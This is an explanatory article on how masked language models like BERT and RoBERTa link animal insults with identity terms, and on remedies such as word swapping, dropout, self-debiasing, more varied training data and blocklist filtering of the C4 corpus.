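Augmentation could do more lasting damage. Suppose a developer building a hate speech filter has the sentence "She is a pig who is stupid", labelled "abusive". The program hides "stupid", the model fills in "lesbian", and the new sentence keeps the old label. A filter trained on enough examples like this would treat "lesbian" as a sign of abuse and give harmless posts by lesbians higher abuse scores. Nobody appears to have reported this happening, but it is the most plausible way for a strange fill-in to cause real harm. Developers can prevent it by checking which identity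 terms the model adds to their abusive examples.

### Can developers weaken the associations?

Takeshita and colleagues discuss several remedies for bias against animals but test none of them, and most would have side effects on identity terms.

The best-known method is to swap words in the training text. To weaken the link between nurses and women, developers add a copy of each sentence with "he" and "she" exchanged, so that "nurse" appears equally often with both. Takeshita and colleagues think this method suits animals poorly because animals have no clear counterparts. Exchanging "cow" and "dog" would teach the model that dogs give milk, and exchanging "horse" and "woman" would produce sentences in which people ride women. Identity terms have clearer opposites, but swapping them also creates errors. Exchanging "deaf" and "hearing" would turn "a court hearing" into "a court deaf" and "Deaf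 people often use sign language" into a false statement about hearing people.

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, so that the model can't rely too much on any single connection. Webster and colleagues (2020) used it to reduce gender bias. It might weaken accidental associations that depend on a few sentences. It would probably do less to stop the model from predicting "deaf" after "who is", because many sentences about people support that prediction. Dropout might also make the model worse at using rare identity terms correctly, since the model has seen few examples of them.

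In self-debiasing, a method that Schick and colleagues proposed in 2021, the program runs the model twice. The second time, it adds a description of the unwanted text, such as "The following text insults disabled people". If a word's probability rises from $p$ to $q$, the program multiplies $p$ by

$$\exp(-\lambda(q - p))$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With $\lambda = 50$ and invented probabilities, a rise from 0.0004 to 0.002 would lower "lesbian" by only 8% before rescaling. A rise from 0.01 to 0.05 would lower "deaf" by 86%. The method therefore hardly affects the very rare words that make up much of the animal lists. It might suppress "deaf" for the wrong reason as well, because a description that mentions disabled people makes disability words more likely even if they aren't insulting.

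Another suggestion is to train models on more varied text. Takeshita and colleagues note that RoBERTa, which was trained on more sources than BERT, gives a wider variety of words for the animals. But it also gives identity terms for slightly more of the animal names than BERT does, so variety alone doesn't remove them. The choice of sources may matter more. Training on text by deaf and LGBTQ writers would expose the model to these words in ordinary sentences about work, family and friends, which could also help filters.

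Correcting for the prior probability is useful when testing for these associations, but it would be a poor way to remove them. The corrected score is a ratio that favours rare words, so a writing tool that relied on it would suggest even stranger words.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) trained models to be less biased on one task, then trained them on another without any special measures. It reports that the improvement can carry over to the second task, in experiments that included detecting hate speech and toxic comments. This approach is more promising than changing a fill-in score because the first round of training targets biased behaviour in a task.

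### What a blocklist removes

The simplest remedy is to ban the words: developers can block them in a model's output or delete every page that contains them from the training text. The developers of BERT and RoBERTa did not filter their training text for harmful content, according to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), a survey of 55 technical reports.

The best evidence on deleting pages comes from *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which studied C4, a collection of web pages that Google used to train its T5 models. C4's creators removed every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine, and it includes "sex" as well as slurs.

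This step reduced C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that remained. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so the filter disproportionately removes detailed articles. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted pages by topic, only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

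Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 such pages. Of those that mentioned "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, as were 36% of those that mentioned "gay". Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. These figures are rough because the sample was small. Most of the sampled pages were offensive or sexual, so the filter did some of what its creators wanted, but it also deleted many of the ordinary sentences from which a model could learn that "lesbian" is a normal word for a person.

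The filter also removed 42% of the pages that a program classified as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it classified as white-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web text.

Later results support them. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the same list to a newer sample of the web. The list removed 4.2% of sentences mentioning Western women and 2.3% of those mentioning Western men. Perspective, which rates the whole sentence, removed 0.13% and 0.11%, respectively. Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't test mentions of disabled or LGBTQ people. They also cite Longpre and colleagues, who found that models trained on text without toxic content became worse at recognizing toxicity.

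T5 was one of the models that rated gender-diverse terms below random nouns in the test by Hafner and colleagues. C4's filter may be part of the reason, but Mixtral did nearly as badly, and its technical report doesn't mention a filter.

Blocking words only in the output does less damage, because the model can still process them in its input. But the block applies in every context, so a writing tool that never suggests "lesbian" won't suggest it even after "She came out as a ___". This would make the tool less useful to a lesbian writing about herself.

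A minimum probability would work better for such a tool. If it showed only words above 0.5%, RoBERTa's "lesbian" would no longer appear after "She is a cow who is ___" but could still appear in sentences where it fits. BERT's "deaf", at almost 1%, would remain, which seems acceptable because a cow can be deaf and the word is not an insult.
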